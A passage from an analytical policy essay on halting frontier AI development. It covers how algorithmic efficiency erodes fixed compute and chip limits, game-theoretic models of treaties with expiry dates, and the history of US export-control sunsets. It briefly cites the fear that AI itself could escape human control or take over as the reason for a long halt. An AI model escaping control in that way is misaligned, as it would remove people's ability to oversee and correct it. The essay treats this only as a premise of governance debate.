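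Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never lived with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. Adaptation could therefore plausibly end the need for controls meant to stop terrorists, but not for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, because they mainly fear that AI itself will escape human control.

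### How long would a halt have to last?

People were arguing about the length of a halt well before MIRI published its draft. In a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. By that he meant legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that governments would probably extend even a temporary pause, because no known method could prove that a new system was safe. The longer they waited, the more computing power would build up and the larger the sudden jump in capabilities would be when training resumed, which would give them another reason not to resume.

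Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, because each extra year would add less to safety research than the one before, while the burden of enforcement and the loss of medical and economic progress would grow. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit when other countries keep taxes high. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

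David Manheim argued for a pause in the same debate. Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) reports that Manheim wanted governments to stop large training runs through "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a version in which the pause would last only until governments had set up a regulatory agency. Anyone could see when such a pause ended, but a lasting authority would replace it.

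Scher and colleagues say that a halt of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want the world to prepare for a long halt. Even if somebody solved alignment quickly, they say, leaders would probably want at least some years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment.

Some critics of the draft prefer what they call Plan A. Governments would first get the race between developers under control, then let AI advance slowly and do safety research with the most capable models they could confidently control. These critics agree that a halt might need to last for decades, but they complain that the draft doesn't clearly distinguish this from the claim that it will. If alignment could be solved sooner, they say, the speed of research matters a great deal, and a ban on AI research would slow it down.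 Stronger models can help with experiments and are also the models researchers most need to study. A long halt would also have to survive thirty years of political change, and the critics report that similar regimes often collapsed in their war games.

They also say that the draft lacks a good exit plan. Its defenders reply that the council could approve new development once researchers produced credible safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe. The defenders think anything more specific would be guesswork, and that people who know more should decide later. One defender suggested that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the council, which might build them a data centre. The critics answer that a council approving development this way would be following Plan A after all, and that the halt would have held back safety research in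 the meantime.

The critics are right about the length of the halt, because uncertainty about how hard alignment is supports only the claim that a halt might need to last decades. The defenders have a fair point about the safety test in the exit plan, but the draft is still wrong to leave out who must apply the test and when.

### Why a fixed chip limit weakens

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a given capability takes less training compute every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

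The same estimate shows how long a fixed limit would last. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log K ÷ log g years to fall by a factor of K.

Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the most the MIRI draft allows. The draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10^22 FLOP, so developers could train such a model without any oversight once the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold. If it falls threefold a year, this takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

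Suppose a training job uses 10,000 H100 chips. The draft lets anyone keep 16 of these chips outside a monitored facility. For the job to run just as quickly on 16 chips, the computation it needs must fall by a factor of 10,000 ÷ 16, or 625. At the same rate, this takes about 5.9 years.

An owner willing to train for longer could do it sooner. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. If the 10,000-chip job originally took 100 days and the small cluster's owner is willing to wait 730, the computing power required needs to fall only about 86-fold, which takes about four years. Hardware also gets cheaper, with performance for the same money improving about 1.3 times a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate,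 the price of a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would fall from about $500,000 to a little over $100,000 in 5.9 years. If developers learn to train one model across many separate small clusters, they could get around the limit even sooner.

The council could respond by lowering the limits. To keep the same capability out of reach for ten years, it would have to cut the cap about 59,000-fold, from 10^24 FLOP to roughly 1.7 × 10^19. By MIRI's figures, a single H100 can perform that many operations in under five hours. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but many of them would exceed the lowered cap.

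Toner distinguishes between controls that target the frontier and controls that target a fixed level of capability. Export controls meant to preserve one country's lead target the frontier, where developers will keep wanting more chips. A ban on superintelligence has to keep everyone below a fixed level, even though nobody knows where that level is. The compute needed to reach it will fall, just as it will for training a model that could help a terrorist.

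### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers refine it. Most later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* finds that the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability directly and also found a median of about tenfold, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400.

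MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest prominent estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute that had produced a given score on a set of benchmarks. The median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

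One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its results varied too widely for anyone to trust the method, from almost no progress to improvements of many thousandfold, depending on the capability level and the models included. Newer models may also score well because developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because they use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and expected a fall of about 13-fold on the same measure over the year to September 2026.

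Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models and finds that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

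The table repeats the two calculations for each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Years from 10,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Scher and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, index of capabilities | 6× | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10× | 2.0 | 2.8 |
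| MIRI, expected rate | 20× | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 | 1.6 |

These rates don't all measure the same thing, and the table assumes that each would continue. But even at the slowest rate, the fixed limits would stay effective for only 10 to 14 years, well short of the decades that Scher and colleagues want to prepare for. At Epoch AI's best guess, they would last less than three years.

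A halt might slow the fall in compute requirements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress came from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. The main one was the transformer, the design used in today's language models. In the paper's experiments, its advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because developers kept increasing their training compute, the gains kept growing without many new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the improvement would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. A cap would stop that growth, and it would also stop the supply of new, stronger models whose outputs developers use to train smaller ones.

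Relying on this would be risky. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data mattered too. A cap might therefore bring the rate closer to Gundlach's 1.6-fold, but nobody has observed how fast progress is under a cap.

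### Restricting research as well

MIRI argues that governments would also have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because better algorithms can increase capabilities even when compute is capped. Without restrictions on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

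The restrictions would have to work very well. For the hundredfold margin between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP to last thirty years, they would have to hold efficiency improvements to about 17% a year, well below Gundlach's low estimate of 60%.

Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, as Peter Barnett points out, and a state might not let inspectors into its classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve much less.

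The restrictions would also burden people outside the field. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and freely published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow and to exempt uses such as self-driving cars. They also argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than tracking researchers would. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is without the restrictions, and readers who think it unlikely will find the burden too great.

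A permanent authority that controlled only chips would have less and less effect, even if the law stayed in force. To remain effective for decades, it would have to cover ever smaller clusters or gain power over research. People who support permanent control because the danger is permanent are therefore supporting wider control than a limit on large training runs.

### Forecasts and end dates

A government that sets an end date is also guessing when the most dangerous systems will arrive, and experts' estimates differ by years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. According to MIRI, OpenAI has said it plans to develop a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

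If the latest of the experts' dates is right, a control that ends in 2030 would lapse three years before AI could automate AI research, and probably before the most dangerous systems existed. If the earliest is right, it would lapse about two years after that automation began, when the danger might be greatest. The 18-month chip ban now before Congress could end in the middle of 2028, only about three months after OpenAI's target date.

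Even a correct forecast of when research will be automated might not show when the danger will peak. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. Ho adds that fast software progress may depend on more training compute, which automation alone does not supply. If they are right, the most dangerous systems could come years after the first automated researchers, and a control timed to end soon after those researchers arrived would end too early. An end date set years ahead is therefore hard to defend whichever forecast is right.

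Faster AI research would not be a reason to make a chip limit permanent either. If automated researchers improve algorithms more quickly, the compute requirement will fall faster and the limit will stop working sooner. Governments would then have less time to put a control in place, and starting late could do more harm than choosing the wrong end date.

Governments could tie reviews to the measured pace of AI progress instead of choosing a date now. In tests on simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. A law could require a new vote on the control whenever such a doubling was detected, and another at least once a year in case the measurement missed something.

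## Models of agreements with an end date

An end date, even a badly chosen one, may help to win consent. A government that would refuse a permanent limit on its AI chips might accept a five-year one, depending largely on what the parties expect to happen when it expires. Political scientists have built models of why states make agreements that expire.

### The expected life of a renewable control

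Suppose a government imposes a control for a term of T years and, at the end of each term, renews it with probability r. The first term is certain. A second follows with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, so the expected life of the control is

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T/(1 − r)

Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to buy chips that carry the control. It would gain $40 million once, perhaps as a subsidy, and lose $4 million each year the control lasts. With five-year terms, its expected loss is $20 million/(1 − r), so it should buy the chips only if r is at most 0.5.

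| Chance of each renewal | Expected life | Chance of lasting more than 20 years | Company's expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 years | 0.2% | $25 million | Gains $15 million |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 6% | $40 million | Breaks even |
| 0.9 | 50 years | 66% | $200 million | Loses $160 million |
| 0.95 | 100 years | 81% | $400 million | Loses $360 million |

The company and the official who drafted the control may disagree about r. A company that believes r is 0.2 accepts because it expects to gain $15 million, while a drafter who believes r is 0.95 expects the company to lose $360 million. If the company shared the drafter's belief, it would want $400 million, ten times the payment on offer. Whether a drafter who didn't disclose this belief would be deceiving the company is a separate, ethical question.

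An end date persuades a careful owner to accept the deal only if the owner is almost sure that renewal won't be routine. Suppose the company thinks r is probably 0.2 but might be 0.95, which would mean an expected life of a hundred years. The company should refuse if it puts the chance that r is 0.95 above 4%.

The calculation makes two large simplifications. It counts a loss in fifty years as heavily as a loss today, although most companies discount future losses. If the company discounts them at 5% a year, it can accept any r up to about 0.72. At 10%, even a permanent control costs it only $40 million in today's money, so the end date makes no difference to its decision. The calculation also keeps r constant, although renewal might become easier as people get used to a control, or harder as evidence against it builds up.

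### Why uncertain states choose short terms

Unlike the company in the example, states that sign a treaty usually have a say over its renewal. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos modelled how they might use it. Two states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. Koremenos treats the agreement as what economists call an experience good, whose value people learn only by using it. The states can sign once for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiation uses up resources, but it lets them reset the division based on what they have learned. She assumes that both states dislike risk, start with the same beliefs and lose something if they break their word.

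Suppose, for illustration, that a cap on training runs is worth 100 to two states together in each five-year term. They intend to split this equally, but one will end up with 90 and the other with 10, and neither knows which. If a state's satisfaction is the square root of its gain, a common way to represent dislike of risk, then an even chance of 90 or 10 is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 40. Renegotiating to an equal split would give it 50. Each state should therefore prefer a five-year term followed by renegotiation, as long as the process of renegotiating uses up less than 10 of its gain. If the worst split they feared was 60 to 40, renegotiation would be worth only about 0.5 to each, and they might as well sign for ten years.

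Koremenos also predicts that states will choose longer terms when their surroundings are noisy, meaning that other events hide the effects of the agreement. A short trial is of little use if nobody can tell what it did. This is a problem for short-term chip controls, because their benefits may remain invisible even though their costs become clear quickly, as chip owners count the sales they lost. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year unless a control works, and no chance if it does. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the control works should be only 52.5% confident after five years without a catastrophe. At the first renewal, opponents could therefore document the lost sales, while supporters would have almost no evidence that the control had worked.

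When Koremenos extends the model to an unlimited future, the states choose between a permanent agreement and a single finite one followed by a permanent one. They are unsure about the division of gains only once, and they learn enough during the finite agreement to commit to a permanent one, so the end date helps them reach a permanent agreement. Koremenos's later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), deals with events that upset an agreement after the states have signed it. In that paper, an end date insures the states against such events, and they should want one more when the future is more uncertain and when they dislike risk more.

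### Treaties in practice

Koremenos tested these ideas on a random sample of treaties from the United Nations' published collection. The sample, described in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), contains 234 agreements made between 1925 and 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged the problems the states faced and another recorded the treaties' terms, which made it harder for either set to fit its answers to the theory. The coders found high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation in 60% of the agreements.

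More than half of the agreements had a finite term. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the share was over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Indefinite duration is the default in international law (see the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*), so these states had to write in an end date. Finite terms were more common where uncertainty was high, as the theory predicts. Among the 76 agreements that involved the United States, executive agreements, which do not go through the Senate's treaty approval process, were far more likely than treaties to concern uncertain matters and to have an end date.

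Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A finite term let both sides sign. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States joined to keep Latin American countries on its side in the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused an agreement with no end date. Cooperation lasted about 25 years. The African producers got better terms at each renewal, so they weren't stuck with a bad deal, but a chip owner can't count on better terms when a control is renewed.

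Koremenos also warns against treating a permanent treaty as a more serious commitment than a temporary one. States may sign a permanent treaty because it is vague and requires little of them. She argues that the coffee agreements required bigger changes in behaviour than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

These data are limited as evidence for off-ramps. The sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show how many failed negotiations would have succeeded with an end date. The agreements are also all between governments, and a company subject to a control is in a different position.

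An agreement can also collapse when the parties learn which of them it favours. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one of two parties, where neither knows which and either can leave at any time. Suppose each party gets 2 a year without the agreement, while under it the favoured party gets an average of 10 and the other gets nothing. Together they are better off with the agreement, but in the simplest version of the model each stays only while it sees at least a 20% chance of being the favoured one. Once they learn which party is favoured, the other leaves. The paper concludes that vague terms and slow rulings can sometimes help by keeping the parties uncertain. It gives the example of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeated losses.

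The two models differ mainly in whether the winner can compensate the loser. In Koremenos's model, the parties can reset their shares of the gains, but in Bowen and colleagues' model they cannot. An end date on a chip treaty would therefore be more useful if the states had something to trade at renewal, such as access to chips or a looser cap for the state that had lost most. Haftel and Thompson argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018) that governments reopen investment treaties after learning the legal and political consequences of their commitments.

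### Shorter terms and easier bargaining

An end date may also speed up negotiations. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models states as first bargaining over the terms of cooperation, then enforcing them by threatening to retaliate against cheating. Enforcement works better if states care about a long future together. But a long future also raises the value of good terms, so each state has more reason to hold out for them.

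Suppose two states disagree about a clause in a chip treaty that is worth 2 a year to whichever gets its way, and each state loses 10 for every year without a treaty. If the treaty lasts five years, the clause is worth 10, and neither should hold out for more than a year to win it. If it lasts fifty years, the clause is worth 100, and they might hold out for up to ten. An end date reduces the incentive to hold out only if the parties expect to reopen the terms. If both expect to renew a five-year treaty on the same terms 90% of the time, its expected life is fifty years, and they have as much reason to hold out as they would over a fifty-year treaty.

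*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements. States took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as those with one. This fits Fearon's theory, though states may also put end dates on matters that are easier to settle.

### Paying to suspend a rule

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies a different provision, the escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. Governments want escape clauses because they can't predict how hard domestic industries will press them for protection, and they are more willing to sign an agreement if they know they can suspend their obligations.

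Using the escape clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time. In the model, a government compares what it would gain this year by breaking the rules, the penalty for using the clause, and the largest penalty it would accept rather than leave for good. Suppose that maximum is 15 and the penalty is 6. A government that would gain 3 by breaking the rules complies. One that would gain 9, or even 25, accepts the penalty, suspends the rules for a year and then returns. If the penalty were 20, the government that stood to gain 25 would leave for good. If it were 1, governments would suspend the rules whenever they felt any pressure.

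Trade records fit this pattern. Under the old world trade agreement, GATT, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed, and countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less demanding rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Negotiators later made the escape clause less demanding to draw governments back to it.

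Such an exemption could help the cloud company too. Suppose its average loss of $4 million a year comes from losing $2 million in nine years out of ten and $22 million in the tenth, when a big customer needs a training run that the control forbids. If it could buy an exemption for $7 million in the bad year, its average loss would fall to $2.5 million. It could then accept a control expected to last 16 years instead of 10, with a renewal chance of up to 0.69. A priced exemption would make the control as acceptable to this owner as a much more believable end date would.

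Rosendorff and Milner consider end dates and planned renegotiation more burdensome than escape clauses and therefore less common. In Koremenos's wider sample, however, the typical agreement has a finite term and no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner also note that the main arms control treaties with the Soviet Union had no clause for temporary suspension, and suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises over missiles than over trade. Chip controls resemble trade in this respect because large companies have a lot of money at stake.

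Another possible reason to keep escape clauses out of arms treaties is that the effects of using one may be irreversible. A country that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again, but a state that suspended a cap on training for a year might use the time to build the model the cap was meant to prevent, and no later penalty would undo that. Escape clauses therefore suit rules on exports, reporting and location checks much better than a ban on superintelligence.

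### Who has to win the vote

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that laws with an end date suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act on what they know, watch the results and decide again with better information. An end date on a domestic law also moves the burden of proof to its supporters, who must win a vote to keep it. Such a law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, but harder to maintain.

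Suppose legislators vote on a chip control every five years. Its supporters have a 40% chance of being able to pass a bill, its opponents have a 20% chance, and the chance of deadlock is 40%. Legislators' views of the danger are the same whether the law has a sunset or a review clause. With a sunset, deadlock ends the control, so r is 0.4 and the expected life is a little over eight years. With a review clause, the control continues after a deadlock, so r is 0.8 and the expected life is 25 years. The cloud company would expect to lose $33 million under the sunset and $100 million under the review clause, and would accept only the sunset.

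Whether this is good depends on whether it is worse to keep a harmful law or to lose a needed one. Gersen's reasoning supports sunsets where a law might do harm that only experience will reveal. Where a lapse could be catastrophic, deadlock is a poor reason to end a control. The example also assumes that supporters find renewal difficult. If legislators routinely renew security laws, a sunset doesn't shift the burden of proof in practice.

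### Promises that the holder later regrets

A government may break even a sincere promise to end a control. Suppose the control is worth $1 million a year to the government, perhaps because it shows who is training large models. Before the company buys the chips, the government needs its consent, so it has good reason to promise an end. Five years later the chips are in place, and the government would lose $1 million a year and gain nothing by ending the control. It renews, although renewal costs the company $4 million a year. Economists call this time inconsistency. A company that foresees it will expect renewal (r close to 1) and refuse at the start, so the government loses a five-year control that both sides would have accepted.

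One remedy is for the government to pay the company $4 million for each year of control instead of $40 million at the beginning. The company would then no longer care how long the control lasted, and the government would have a reason to end it as soon as it was worth less than $4 million a year. This works only if the government keeps paying, but the company can check that every year, whereas it can't test a promised end date until the date arrives.

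States have better protection if renewal needs their consent, since each can refuse. The flexHEG proposal to let a majority of signers keep the current rules in force would weaken that protection. Elections add another risk. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model negotiations in which one government may lose office, and point out that its successors may not honour what it signed. A new government could abandon a control early, or keep one that its predecessor had promised to end.

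A broken promise would hurt some parties much more than others. A cloud company that scraps its chips after six years loses at most $24 million on them, however often the government renews the control, so for $40 million it could accept even a permanent one. Renewal matters to it only if it plans to buy more chips of the same kind. A chip maker sells successive generations of chips, so it bears the costs of design and lost sales for as long as the control lasts. For a state, the yearly loss may grow, because a long limit on AI could leave its economy and armed forces further behind a rival's. No single payment is likely to make up for that, so states have the most reason to insist on a way out and short-term chip owners have the least.

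### Waiting for the end

An end date that everyone believes creates a different problem, because a rival can prepare for it. Suppose a rival developer could spend $8 million now on sites, power supplies and staff, and would make $20 million from its head start if the control ended on time. Preparing is profitable on average if 20 × (1 − r) is more than 8, or r is below 0.6. The cloud company accepts the control only if r is at most 0.5. With these figures, any end date believable enough to win over the company also gives the rival a reason to prepare. With different figures, some values of r could satisfy the company without making it profitable for the rival to prepare, but a more believable date would still make preparing more attractive.

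Before an agreement ends, states can build chip factories and power stations, or collect chips they are not yet allowed to use for large training runs. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to prefer a short term, because it can bargain for more at the end. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines how states use sunset and withdrawal clauses to reach agreement with a rising power. Chip makers can design products for when the restrictions end. Chip owners can keep old chips running and put off buying new ones, which is bearable for 18 months but hardly for ten years.

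States may also be tempted to cheat just before a treaty ends. If two states are certain that their treaty will expire in December, neither can punish cheating in November by refusing to cooperate in January. Each then expects the other to cheat in the last year, so the threat to stop cooperating no longer deters cheating in the year before. By the same reasoning, cooperation can break down in every earlier year. A fair chance of renewal prevents this because both states then have future cooperation to lose. Negotiators therefore need the chance of renewal, r, to be low enough that reluctant states join but high enough that they comply.

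A rival that waits for a control to expire does less harm if the control exists to buy time. A rival that holds back for five years because it expects to be free afterwards is at least complying during that time, when it might otherwise have turned to smuggling. Its waiting may not matter if governments use those years to build the defences that Toner describes, but it matters a great deal if the danger is the same when the term ends and the rival is ready to train a much larger model immediately. Governments could reduce that risk by raising a cap in steps, so that no single date brought an increase large enough to be worth preparing for.

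### What the models assume

In the models, an end date can make agreement possible among parties who would refuse a permanent commitment. These parties are unsure how they will fare, can learn from experience and can refuse new terms. Two major powers negotiating a chip treaty are in a fairly similar position. A chip owner under a national law is not, because the legislature decides whether to renew the law and the owner can only lobby.

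Koremenos and Bowen and colleagues also assume that the parties start with the same beliefs, so an end date works by limiting a risk that everyone sees. In the cloud company's case, it works because the company thinks renewal is unlikely and the drafter thinks it is almost certain. The company would no longer consent if the two compared estimates, and it might also stop consenting after seeing controls renewed. A company that initially saw a 4% chance that r was 0.95 should raise that to about 17% after one renewal and 48% after two, and would be much harder to persuade the next time a government offered it a temporary control.

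## What happened to export controls and security laws that had expiry dates

How often governments have renewed similar laws helps show whether an end date for AI chip governance is believable. The closest precedent is the American power to control exports, which the Commerce Department now uses for AI chips. That power was officially temporary from 1940 to 2018, but the current law has no expiry date.

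### Temporary export controls, 1940 to 2018

In July 1940, with Europe at war, Congress allowed the president to restrict exports of military equipment and of the materials and machinery needed to make it. The president only had to decide that a restriction was necessary for national defence and issue a proclamation describing the goods, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. Two years later, Congress extended the power to civilian goods.

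After World War II, Congress announced a general policy of ending "emergency wartime controls", but it kept export controls and gave each extension a definite expiry date. The first reason for keeping them was economic, according to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The war had wrecked farms and factories in Europe and East Asia, foreign buyers were competing for American goods, and Congress wanted to hold down prices at home.

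The Cold War soon became another reason to keep export controls. Congress described the *Export Control Act of 1949* as a "continuation of authority" over exports. The Act listed protection against shortages as its first purpose, followed by foreign policy and national security. Congress still regarded the controls as temporary, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, and the Act was due to lapse in 1951. By then the United States was fighting in Korea. Congress renewed the Act that year and again in 1953, 1956, 1958, 1960, 1962 and 1965, mostly without changing it. The main change came in 1962, when Congress widened the power to cover goods that could add to a hostile country's economic strength as well as its military strength.

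Because the power had an expiry date, its supporters could keep it while changing the reason for it from post-war shortages to restricting trade with the Soviet bloc. If Congress had instead tied the power to the shortages, the condition for ending it might have been met in the 1950s, and supporters would then have needed a new law to restrict that trade.

Renewal brought more reform once companies began to complain. By the late 1960s, American controls were stricter than those of the country's allies, and exporters said they were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors. Congress replaced the 1949 Act with the Export Administration Act of 1969. Officials could still restrict goods that buyers could get elsewhere, but they now had to explain why to Congress. They also had to give exporters reasons for refusing or delaying a licence. When Congress renewed the Act in 1974 and 1977,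 it set time limits for decisions on licences. The expiry dates were the same kind as before, but now an organised group with money at stake wanted something from each renewal, and chip companies would be in a similar position.

### When the law lapsed and the controls continued

In 1976 Congress let the 1969 Act lapse. President Ford kept the controls in force by invoking the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law. Congress later revived the 1969 Act and then replaced it with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which also lapsed several times. Each time, the president invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives presidents broad control over foreign transactions once they have declared a national emergency. Fergusson and colleagues list six such orders, issued in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 (two) and 2001.

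The last of these was the longest. Congress had revived the 1979 Act for about ten months, until 20 August 2001. Three days before it ran out, President Bush declared an emergency, saying that the Act's expiry would give foreigners unrestricted access to American technology. Presidents renewed this emergency every year, 17 times by August 2018. Apart from the ten-month revival, the whole system of export controls on civilian technology relied on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018.

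*Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) describes three attempts by Congress to pass a proper law during this time. The House passed a new Act in 1996, but the Senate only held a hearing. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another version 20 to 0, but a few senators worried about national security kept it from a vote of the full chamber. In September 2001 the Senate passed a third version 85 to 14. Two House committees rewrote it, and it never became law.

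The bill had 85 votes in the Senate but failed, partly because nobody had much to lose from delay. Exporters still needed licences, and officials could still refuse to grant them. A sunset puts pressure on a legislature only if the controls end when the date passes, and here the president could always keep them in force.

Supporters of a new Act complained that emergency law restricted how officials could run export controls and exposed their decisions to legal challenge. But these problems affected administrators, and Congress tolerated them for 24 years.

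### Did the permanent Act bring more oversight?

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Unlike the earlier Acts, it has no expiry date. The table shows who could check the export control power at each stage.

| Period | Legal basis | How long it lasted | Main checks on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1949 | Wartime laws and extensions | Short terms, which Congress kept extending | A vote at each extension |
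| 1949–1969 | Export Control Act | Two to four years at a time | A vote at each renewal; little public comment and almost no review by courts |
| 1969–1979 | Export Administration Act of 1969 | Renewed in 1974 and 1977, with a lapse in 1976 | Reports to Congress on restricting goods available elsewhere; reasons for exporters |
| 1979–1994 | Export Administration Act of 1979 | Several lapses, which presidents filled with emergency orders | Yearly renewal, report and testimony for controls based on foreign policy |
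| 1994–2018 | Emergency powers, apart from ten months | One year at a time | The president's own decision to renew; courts had more scope to intervene |
| Since 2018 | Export Control Reform Act | No end date | Yearly report to Congress; more agencies involved in some licences |

The strongest regular checks were in the 1979 Act. Controls based on foreign policy, rather than national security, expired each year unless the administration renewed them. To renew them, it had to report to Congress on how they served the country's foreign policy or its international obligations. The Commerce Secretary also had to testify about them at least once a year. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the 2018 Act abolished this separate category, along with the yearly renewal, report and testimony.

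Most of the new checks operate inside the government. Officials must assess how a proposed export would affect the American defence industry, and refuse a licence if the harm would be significant. For a few sensitive technologies, a majority of the agencies involved must now approve a licence. Previously, the Commerce Department could overrule the others. These rules make it harder to approve an export, but they don't help anyone who thinks a control is unnecessary. The Act also raised the maximum civil fine and let the department's investigators run undercover operations.

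The courts gained no larger role. Wallerstein and Snyder found that, from 1949 on, decisions about what to control were largely exempt from public comment and "virtually immune from judicial review". The 2018 Act has a similar exemption. In this respect it protected exporters less than emergency law did, since one complaint about emergency law was that exporters could challenge it.

The permanent Act brought less outside oversight than the 1979 Act. It improved on the emergency period in one way, because Congress itself now defined the power and presidents no longer had to treat the lack of a law as a crisis. But some sanctions against the spread of weapons stayed under emergency law, and presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency after the Act passed.

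Supporters of a permanent authority over chips can fairly answer that a law without an end date can still require yearly reports and testimony. But once officials no longer needed a renewal, Congress had less to bargain with, and the duties that had come with temporary powers were easy to drop. The Commerce Department has since written its main chip rules under the 2018 Act without needing a vote in Congress.

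A permanent power also doesn't guarantee that each control under it will last. The 1979 Act itself required licences for police equipment such as restraints and fingerprinting tools. The 2018 Act has no such requirement, so the controls survive only as regulations. Fergusson and colleagues point out that officials could remove them without asking Congress, but consider this unlikely.

### Sunsets that became permanent laws

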